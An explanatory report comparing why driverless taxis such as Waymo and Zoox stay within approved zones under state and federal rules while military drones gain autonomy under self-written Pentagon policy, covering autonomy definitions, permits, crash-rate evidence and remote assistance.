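# Why driverless cars are confined to set areas while military drones gain autonomy, and how the regulatory pressure differs

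## Driverless cars and autonomous drones in 2026

A driverless car drives with no human driver responsible for it at any moment. Several companies now run such cars as taxis, but each accepts rides only inside a zone that it has prepared and regulators have allowed. A military drone is an uncrewed aircraft that an armed force uses for surveillance, transport or attack. Most drones still need a pilot on the ground, but armed forces are letting software handle more of the navigation and final approach to a target, with fewer outside checks than taxi companies face. Drone software appears to have more latitude than driverless-car software, but how far this is true depends partly on the meaning of "autonomous", because car engineers and weapons policy writers measure autonomy on separate scales.

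### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards, defines six levels of automation for cars in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (software that can drive wherever a typical human driver could). The level depends on how a human and the software divide the work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to what happens there, and on which of them takes over when a part fails or conditions change.

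At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and remains the driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead on a crowded freeway. The driver must be ready to take control at any time, with or without warning. People commonly call such systems driver assistance, although in its table SAE uses that name only for the simpler Level 1.

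A Level 3 system does all the driving in limited conditions, such as stop-and-go freeway traffic. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If a computer fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, the software must bring the car to a safe stop. SAE's examples of Level 4 include a vehicle that runs at low speed in designated urban centres. Driverless taxis are also Level 4.

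An SAE level applies to whichever driving feature is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. The level does not rate skill or safety, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it.

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 also has an operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather for which its maker designed it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain is often a better guide to the technical achievement than the level is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, whereas a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. According to a footnote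 in the same document, makers may also limit the domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue and risk management. A small service area is therefore not proof of weak software, because the limit may be technical, legal, regulatory or commercial.

A taxi company's service area is the mapped zone where it accepts rides. The operational design domain is a broader idea because it also includes conditions such as weather. Heavy snow can put a street outside the domain for an afternoon even though the street is still in the service area.

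Driverless taxis also rely on remote assistance, in which staff advise a car when its software can't decide how to proceed, but don't steer it continuously. For example, a car might stop because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The software still does all the driving. SAE International uses the term remote driving for cases where a distant person steers and brakes in real time, and it does not count this as automation. By that standard, a soldier who flies a drone over a video link is a remote driver.

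### Autonomy in weapons

The most widely used categories for weapons come from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department (the Pentagon) has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The White House ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but the definitions here come from the 2023 revision (*DoDD 3000.09*).

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track potential targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon in. Software that keeps a drone on its operator's chosen target during the last part of the flight is usually called terminal guidance. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American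 drone that destroys itself on impact, were piloted by a human until the final dive and could then pursue the selected target even after losing their data link.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks enemy radar transmitters, arguably met this definition. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Department of Defense describes their typical use as defending a base or a crewed ship against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to select each target manually.

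The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions imply. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

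Policy also affects whether a weapon operates as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, as supervised by an operator. But its chief executive said in 2023 that a human must make the final decision on each target the drone finds. The drones therefore reportedly operate as semi-autonomous weapons, although they could be autonomous.

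The SAE levels classify systems by who drives, and the Pentagon's categories classify them by who selects the target. A drone that takes off, navigates without satellite signals and dives on a bunker with no pilot involved is therefore semi-autonomous if a person picked the bunker. An unarmed reconnaissance drone that does all its own flying falls outside the directive. In a taxi, the closest equivalent to selecting a target is choosing the destination, which the passenger does and which SAE International leaves out of its definition of the driving task. In this narrow respect, a driverless taxi and a semi-autonomous drone divide the work between human and software in the same way. The word "autonomous" obscures this similarity. It also obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication with the outside, which is why SAE International avoids it.

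### Where each technology stands

Driverless taxis keep to set areas, but those areas are growing fast. Waymo, the driverless taxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, reached 14 cities in early September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a single week, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). The cars have nobody at the wheel, but they are still Level 4 rather than Level 5 because passengers cannot choose an address outside the zone.

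Military drones have less autonomy than their reputation suggests. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, judged that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and then plans its route, finds its target and chooses how to strike, all on board. Russia's V2U had come closest, while most uncrewed systems still depended on a continuous link to an operator. The same paper later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the first judgement. The conflict may partly come from different definitions of autonomy. A drone that can select and engage a target by itself, as the V2U reportedly can, meets the Pentagon's definition even if it can't do everything on the CSIS list. The trend towards more autonomy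 is clearer. Target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, and in September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. By early December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

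### Five possible explanations

Even with these corrections, a taxi company needs permission from outside bodies before it opens a zone, while an armed force mostly needs only its own approval. At least five things could explain why the two technologies have spread differently.

It isn't obvious in advance whether driving a car or operating a military drone is the harder task to automate. Driving may be harder because a car on a city street has to anticipate pedestrians and cyclists a few feet away, while a drone at altitude meets few obstacles. The airport shuttles support the idea that simpler surroundings make high automation easier. But hardly anyone on a city street is trying to make the car fail. A drone near a front line may face jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys, all of which the Pentagon lists as causes of weapon failure, while it looks for a target that is hiding.

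Jobs differ in how much error they tolerate as well as in difficulty, so the same software can be good enough for one and useless for another. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. If one ride in ten thousand injured somebody, a rate invented for illustration, that would mean about 150 injuries a month in one state. A cheap strike drone that missed on one flight in ten could still be well worth launching. The error that matters most for a weapon is an "unintended engagement", the Department of Defense's term for force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The department's directive requires developers to reduce the risk of this to "acceptable levels". It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could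 reach only by never firing.

Regulation is the most common explanation for the difference between driverless cars and military drones. Civilian authorities can refuse a car company access to their roads, whereas Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon wrote for itself and can rewrite. The directive still requires testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. CSIS attributes part of Russia's lead with the V2U to its freedom from the ethical and regulatory limits that Western forces accept. If that is right, rules also affect military autonomy, and the contrast between civilian and military systems is partly a contrast between countries.

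A company that expects to be sued when its software hurts someone also has a reason to keep its cars on streets it knows well, even where the law would let them go further. SAE's footnote about risk management fits this. Liability is less clear for weapons. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target would bear responsibility for an unlawful strike.

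The incentives also differ. A taxi company that removes the driver saves a wage, and it can do so one city at a time. A drone that loses its radio link is often lost, so software that can finish the flight alone immediately pays for itself. Labour is also scarce, and CSIS counts three to six people behind a single drone strike in Ukraine. Losing a crewed aircraft can also require a large rescue effort. CSIS reports that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. The Pentagon has sought more money for autonomy accordingly. Its autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

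These explanations overlap. A strict rule may simply write the public's low tolerance for crashes into law, and liability works largely by changing a company's incentives. The difficulty of the task also depends on how many errors are allowed.

### Choosing cases that can separate them

Comparing only driverless taxis with strike drones cannot settle much, because the taxis are civilian ground vehicles and the drones are military aircraft. Including civilian drones and military ground vehicles helps separate the effect of military use from the effect of operating in the air.

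| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Driverless taxis; cars with driver assistance | Uncrewed ground vehicles |
| Air | Delivery drones | Strike drones |

If the difficulty of the task explains most of the difference, whether a vehicle drives or flies should matter more than whether it is civilian or military. Delivery drones should have spread more freely than driverless taxis, and military ground vehicles should lag behind military drones. If regulation, liability or tolerance of error explains most of it, civilian or military use should matter more. Delivery drones should then face tight limits even though they fly in open air, and armies should be using self-driving vehicles that no city would license.

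Regulation, liability, tolerance of error and incentives all change between the grid's civilian and military columns, so separating their effects requires comparisons within a column. China and Britain run or plan driverless services under laws different from American ones, which allows a comparison of different rules for roughly the same task. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, built a vehicle without a steering wheel, which conflicted with federal safety standards that assume one. The histories of Cruise, formerly General Motors' driverless taxi business, and of the carmaker Tesla are relevant to the consequences of a crash for the company behind the software. On the military side, incentives are strongest in the war in Ukraine, and the Pentagon's directive is the clearest written example of an armed force regulating itself. Two older cases are relevant to error and liability: a US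 warship shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988, and the Patriot air-defence missile system attacked friendly aircraft in 2003. United Nations bodies have dealt with both cars and weapons, so rule-making for the two can be compared at the same international level.

Nine cases or pairs of cases are too few for statistical analysis, and the selection leans towards the United States, where agencies publish much of the relevant paperwork. The cells of the grid also differ in ways their labels don't show. For instance, a delivery drone carries no passengers, so a failure in the air endangers only people below.

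## Waymo and city-by-city expansion

Waymo expanded to 14 cities one at a time, repeating roughly the same steps in each. In some places a regulator can block a step. Following the steps helps show which limits come from the law and which Waymo has chosen.

### Opening a new city

Waymo starts by mapping the new area. Staff drive its cars by hand while sensors record the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The map gives the software the layout of a junction in advance, so it mainly has to deal with whatever is moving. But maps go out of date, for instance when a road crew closes a lane, so the software must also cope with streets that no longer match the map.

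Next comes supervised testing, in which the software drives and a trained person sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo tested in Sacramento for weeks with technicians in the cars before it had permission to carry passengers there, according to KALW's *Waymo expanding to Sacramento, San Diego* (2026). When the company is satisfied, it takes the technicians out. Its own employees usually take the first driverless rides, followed by members of the public who have signed up. When Waymo began to open Denver, San Diego and Tampa in this way on 2 September 2026, tens of thousands of people had asked for access, Compton reported. On 14 October the company let anyone with its app hail a car in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, as it announced in *From the road* (2026).

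### California's two agencies

In California, two state agencies must approve a driverless taxi service before it can charge for rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may sell rides in them. The commission explained this division in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which approved Waymo's latest expansion.

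A company that applies to the DMV must name the operational design domain of its cars. The DMV issues a permit once it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. To add territory, the company must apply again and wait for a decision.

The CPUC then reviews the company's passenger safety plan, which explains, for example, how riders will find the right car, how they can reach staff during a trip, and what happens if someone outside the car threatens them. The commission itself rules on a company's first application. Its staff handle later changes and check only whether the plan follows the commission's existing rules.

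| Area added | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | CPUC review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | 241 days |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | 42 days |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 days |
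| Rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, much of Southern California | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | 198 days |

The 2026 review took much longer than the two before it, partly because on 1 May the staff asked Waymo for more information about how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders when something disrupts the whole service. Waymo also took 68 days to file after the DMV's approval, compared with about a week the previous two times.

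San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System and its taxi advisory committee protested. The transit system feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys, and it wanted local governments to have a say in whether driverless taxis could operate. The committee warned of lost jobs. Waymo replied that the CPUC had already refused to give cities a veto. The CPUC's staff agreed that the protests reopened settled policy questions, which belonged in a separate rule-making, and that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals wrote in support, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several groups for blind people.

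California's approval of Waymo's robotaxi expansion covers 18 counties, which hold most of the state's population, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026). Before the DMV's November 2025 decision, Waymo had to keep mainly to the San Francisco Peninsula, San José and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News's *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

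### States with lighter rules, and Washington, D.C.

Some states require far less than California. Florida, for example, requires insurance and a car that can stop safely if its software fails, but companies don't have to apply for each new area. Yet Waymo began admitting riders in Tampa and San Diego on the same day, and later opened to everyone in both cities on the same day. If California's permits were the main thing slowing Waymo, Tampa should have opened well before San Diego. The CPUC's review may have delayed the San Diego launch by a couple of months, since Waymo had promised in November 2025 to admit its first riders there by "mid-2026", according to CBS News. Two cities are weak evidence, especially as Waymo may prefer to launch in batches, but they suggest that the company's own preparation can take as long as California's paperwork.

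In Washington, D.C., the law keeps driverless taxis off the streets. The District allows only testing with an operator in the car, as Fischer and Reinstein (2026) explain in *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*. By December 2025, Waymo had been mapping and testing there for over a year. A bill to permit driverless service was stuck in a D.C. Council committee because the committee's chairman, Charles Allen, would not move it until the city published an overdue safety study, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025).

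Allen introduced his own bill in May 2026 and published a much more cautious version in November. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes the changes. Each company could run at most 200 cars, with at most 800 across the city, and only a new law could raise the cap. The operator would legally be the driver. If the automated system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, the law would presume it was in control. Even if the Council passed the bill before the end of 2026, Rogers thinks paid service is unlikely before 2028. The bill needs money in an approved city budget and a 30-day review by Congress. City officials would then have 225 days to open applications, and companies would need at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the District before applying.

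The revised bill would also let drivers for ride-hailing apps bargain collectively, a right that independent contractors generally lack under federal law. Organised labour has been the most effective opponent of driverless cars in state politics. In the first months of 2026, groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO helped block bills in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). They objected over safety and local control as well as jobs. Some regulatory pressure on driverless taxis would therefore remain even if everyone agreed the cars were safe.

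### Who set which limit

The limit on Waymo's operating area is a ban in Washington and the company's own decision in Florida. In California, Waymo proposes an area, which becomes a legal boundary when the DMV approves it. That boundary now extends well beyond the zone Waymo serves, because the company still has to supply cars, depots, chargers and maps.

California's approval also covers freeways and every speed limit, Electrek reports. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways but chose to suspend the service in 2026 after its cars made dangerous mistakes there.

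Waymo also proposed its own weather limits. It asked California for permission to drive by day and night and in rain, fog and hail, excluding only widespread snow and ice. California approved the request, which made that exclusion binding on the company. Of Waymo's new cities, Denver is where snow will matter most.

### Crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures count every such crash, whoever caused it.

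Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires crash and mileage figures for both. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires from every company with automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo describes two adjustments alongside its results to March 2026. It raises the human crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and it gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crashes are more likely in dense city centres than in suburbs.

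The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property, cases where a human was driving and events that weren't crashes, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. That left 736 crashes, including those of companies other than Waymo. The researchers then read each account and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

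Waymo's cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower.

| Source | Waymo's miles | Compared with | Type of crash | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million, to December 2024 | All drivers in the same urban areas | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer (60% to 76%) |
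| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | All drivers, weighted by neighbourhood | Any injury | 82% fewer (79% to 85%) |
| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | All drivers, weighted by neighbourhood | Serious injury or death | 94% fewer (83% to 99%) |

The intervals in the table are approximate and come from a Poisson calculation on the number of Waymo crashes, with the human rate treated as exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. None of the intervals allows for errors in the method, such as a wrong guess about unreported crashes, and these errors may well matter more than chance.

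One objection to this evidence is that Waymo produces much of it. The IIHS study partly addresses this, since its authors don't work for Waymo and used a different method. But they still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to publish. Other driverless companies release little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

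Another objection is that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and a careful driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that the average is the right standard for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. On modern cars, it can cite a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Waymo carried out its insurance research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so this study isn't independent either.

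The results also vary by city and warrant caution. In San Francisco, the IIHS researchers found only 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the crashes in the IIHS study injured nobody. The researchers also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its comparison towards the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's method seems fairer in principle, but it changes the result substantially and depends on a model. In Austin, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 4% higher than for humans, based on a small sample.

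Waymo does best at junctions, where its cars had 13 injury crashes to March 2026 against an expected 340. It does least well in rear-end crashes, with 73 against an expected 139. This makes sense, because software can avoid running a red light but can't do much about an inattentive driver behind the car.

Critics also note that the cars keep to mapped city roads and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to measure well (Quartz, 2026). The restriction to mapped roads doesn't undermine the comparison with human drivers, who were on similar roads, but it means the results provide little evidence of how the cars would perform on freeways or in snow.

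### How many miles would prove it

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports roughly 1.1 to 1.4 road-crash deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Assuming a human rate of 1.2, a driverless fleet that has driven for a while without a death may be safer than human drivers, or it may have been lucky.

If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, one needs a distance over which a fleet with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of avoiding any death:

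e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / (1.2 per 100 million miles) ≈ 250 million miles.

Waymo has now driven further than that, but its cars have been involved in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and somebody in another car died. The human rate includes deaths in such crashes, so a fair test has to count this one. One death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. Waymo therefore hasn't yet met the standard on deaths alone, though nothing suggests that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

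Showing a modest improvement would take far longer. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 12 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at the same level of confidence, that it was any safer. These calculations also assume that the fleet stays the same, but Waymo keeps updating its software and is adding a new vehicle, the Ojai, so a strict critic could restart the count with every change.

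Researchers therefore look at injuries. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.23 serious crashes per million miles, nearly 20 times the death rate used above. At that rate, 13 million miles without a serious crash would be enough. Waymo drove more than that in Phoenix alone in 2024. This approach assumes that software that avoids injuries also avoids deaths, which is likely but could be wrong if the software had a rare fault that showed up only at high speed.

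A regulator who required proof about deaths before allowing service would never allow any, because no company could drive 250 million miles in a city before opening there. Every permit therefore depends on evidence from other cities and on being able to stop the cars if something goes wrong. Opening one area at a time limits the harm from a mistake while that evidence builds up.

### Failures that crash rates miss

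Several of Waymo's worst problems in 2025 and 2026 hardly appear in its crash rates. The most serious was on freeways, where its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and stopped using freeways. A recall is the formal process for correcting a safety defect under federal law, and for a driverless car the remedy can be new software. Construction zones are hard for a car that relies on a map because the cones and temporary lanes don't match the map. Human drivers also misread these zones, but they do so individually, whereas a fault in Waymo's software is in every car at once, so one kind of error took the whole fleet off freeways.

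Waymo's cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Drivers must generally stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may run into the road. Injury figures don't include cases where a car drives past the bus and hits nobody, even though this is dangerous. Separately, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't write the rules, opened an inquiry after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, according to Teoh and colleagues.

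A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed another weakness, Waymo's reliance on remote staff. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but many cars sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars stood still in junctions and blocked traffic. The consequences were mostly political. San Diego's transit agency cited the episode in its protest, and before approving the 2026 expansion, the CPUC asked Waymo how it would handle disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and its plans for informing riders, which satisfied the CPUC's staff.

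More jams followed on 4 July 2026. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that later that month the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had earlier welcomed Waymo as good for the local economy, backed a bill in Congress to control driverless cars more tightly, particularly around emergency crews. San Francisco can't refuse the cars under state law, so it has to look for help elsewhere.

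NHTSA had taken up the same complaint a few weeks before. In July its head, Jonathan Morrison, called on driverless-car companies to fix the problems that make their cars get in the way of emergency crews, and planned to meet them about it. He pointed out that crews don't bring extra people to an emergency to drive stranded cars away. Claims Journal reports that the agency also wants to write driving-behaviour tests for automated cars, although it has been removing other requirements it considers outdated.

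These cases suggest that civilian regulators tolerate some error. Waymo's cars broke important traffic rules, blocked streets and hindered emergency crews. Regulators responded mainly by demanding corrections and information, and a month after NHTSA's demand, California let the company expand into most of the state.

### Remote assistance

The power cut showed how much a driverless fleet can still depend on people. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, studied drone crews as a doctoral student. She thinks the taxi companies are repeating the armed forces' early mistakes. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises her argument.

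The first problem is delay, because video takes time to reach a remote assistant and the reply takes time to return. In one incident, a Waymo assistant told a car to turn left at a light that looked yellow on the video but had already turned red. Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and Cummings would like them to be closer. Moving them would remove only part of the delay, since the cars also depend on patchy mobile networks.

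Workload is harder to manage because it swings between extremes. People who supervise many machines get bored when nothing happens and can be overwhelmed when many problems arise at once. A power cut is the worst case because hundreds of cars run into the same problem at the same time. A company that staffs for an average day will then have too few people, but staffing for the worst day means paying most of them to wait the rest of the time.

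The US military rewrote its courses for drone operators once it understood which skills the work required, but no American regulation sets qualifications for the people who advise driverless cars. Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to hold a local driving licence and retrains them every six months. The revised D.C. bill would let the city require a licence, limit working hours and set the number of cars per remote operator.

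A short delay is less dangerous for a Waymo taxi than for a remotely piloted drone because Waymo's assistants don't steer, except when their advice is out of date, as it was at the red light. Waymo also has to share its assistants among many cars to save money on drivers, whereas a single drone strike can occupy several people.

Losing contact, however, is easier for a military drone to handle than for a driverless taxi, even though the taxi depends less on the link. The drone may be able to fly to a safe area or land by itself. A taxi that can't decide what to do has to stop somewhere, and on a busy street it becomes an obstacle.

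### Costs and revenue

Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of its other experimental businesses, so the cost of a driverless ride isn't public. Before Waymo can save on drivers' wages in a new city, it has to pay for mapping, testing, a depot and chargers. It then needs enough rides in a small enough area to earn that money back.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger, Hubbard reports. Each paid mile therefore has to cover the cost of nearly two. Spreading the same cars over a larger zone adds empty miles, because the nearest free car is further away. This gives Waymo a commercial reason to serve less than the full area that California has approved. Airports help because they bring a steady flow of long trips, and Waymo added San Antonio's airport when it opened its service in that city to everyone.

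The company also needs more cars. In May 2026 it had roughly 3,000, and its target for the end of the year was a million rides a week, according to Electrek. With 3,000 cars, that would be about 48 rides per car per day, which seems implausible because each car must also charge, be cleaned and drive to its next passenger. Almost 1,000 new Ojai vehicles were waiting in Arizona in August. Until enough of them are in service, sending cars to a new city leaves fewer for existing ones.

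This helps explain why the cap in the D.C. bill may deter companies more than the fees would. Under the May version, a company would have paid $6 million to apply and obtain a permit. Under the revised version, it would pay $15,000 to apply and $750 per car, or $165,000 for a full fleet of 200. It would also owe 7.5 cents per mile, half the earlier rate. But Rogers estimates that a third or more of the cars would be charging, in cleaning or under repair at any time, which leaves at most about 130 on the road. Revenue from those cars would have to cover the same mapping and local testing costs that a much larger fleet would cover in a city with no cap.

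## Zoox and the federal rules for cars

California's permits and the proposed cap in Washington, D.C. come from state and local government. The federal government regulates how makers build cars, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws. A driverless car doesn't fit this division well, because its software is part of the equipment the maker supplies, which is a federal matter, but also does the work of a licensed human driver, which is a state matter.

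NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet every applicable standard and can sell a new model without NHTSA's prior approval, though NHTSA can challenge the certification afterwards. In aviation, by contrast, federal authorities have traditionally approved each new type of aircraft in advance and controlled who flies it and how air traffic moves, according to *U.S. Department of Robots?*, a legal analysis from about 2016.

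No federal standard yet covers how well software drives. A company that adds an automated driving system to a car with ordinary controls can certify the car like any other. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains that Zoox needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet did not because Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals.

### A car without a brake pedal

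Amazon's Zoox designed its taxi from scratch. Four passengers sit in two rows that face each other, and none of them has the view or the controls needed to drive. The design conflicts most clearly with the federal brake standard, which requires a pedal. Other standards require wipers and defrosters to keep the windscreen clear, and mirrors to show what is behind. Morrison, NHTSA's head, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal that no standard requires a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly.

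Zoox at first certified that its vehicles met the federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022, Just Auto reports. In its 2025 request for an exemption, Zoox still defended the certification as a reasonable reading of the rules, but acknowledged NHTSA's view that the rules require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors even in a car that no human will drive. Because makers certify their own vehicles, a company with an unusual reading of a standard can build its vehicles first and argue about them for years.

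### The demonstration exemption of August 2025

NHTSA ended the dispute by granting an exemption for demonstrations and closing its investigation. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all federal standards. The agency had granted this kind of exemption to 347 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024, and in 2025 it opened the program to American-built ones.

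NHTSA's (2025) letter to Zoox contains 28 conditions, many of which concern driving rather than design. Zoox could use only listed routes and areas, on roads with speed limits of up to 40 mph in Foster City, California, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. It had to keep the vehicles off the road in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or smoke, in winds above 25 mph, and where large quantities of leaves covered the surface. To change a route or the operating conditions, it had to ask NHTSA first and allow at least 45 days for an answer. The vehicles could leave their permitted area only briefly, to react safely to an emergency.

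Zoox could carry members of the public but not charge them. It could run at most 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met the agency to discuss the results. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the vehicles were running, ready to stop any of them.

Zoox had to report much more than crashes. It had five business days to notify NHTSA if a vehicle was stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and couldn't proceed without help. Each month it had to report every unplanned intervention by remote staff, every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds and every mile driven. Federal rules don't require driverless companies in general to report their mileage.

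### The commercial exemption of July 2026

To charge fares, Zoox needed an exemption under Part 555, the regulation that lets NHTSA excuse a limited number of vehicles from particular standards for a limited time. The manufacturer must establish one of four legal grounds and show that the exemption would serve the public interest. Zoox applied on the ground that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. A car can qualify on this ground even if it lacks a required part, because the comparison is of the whole vehicle's safety.

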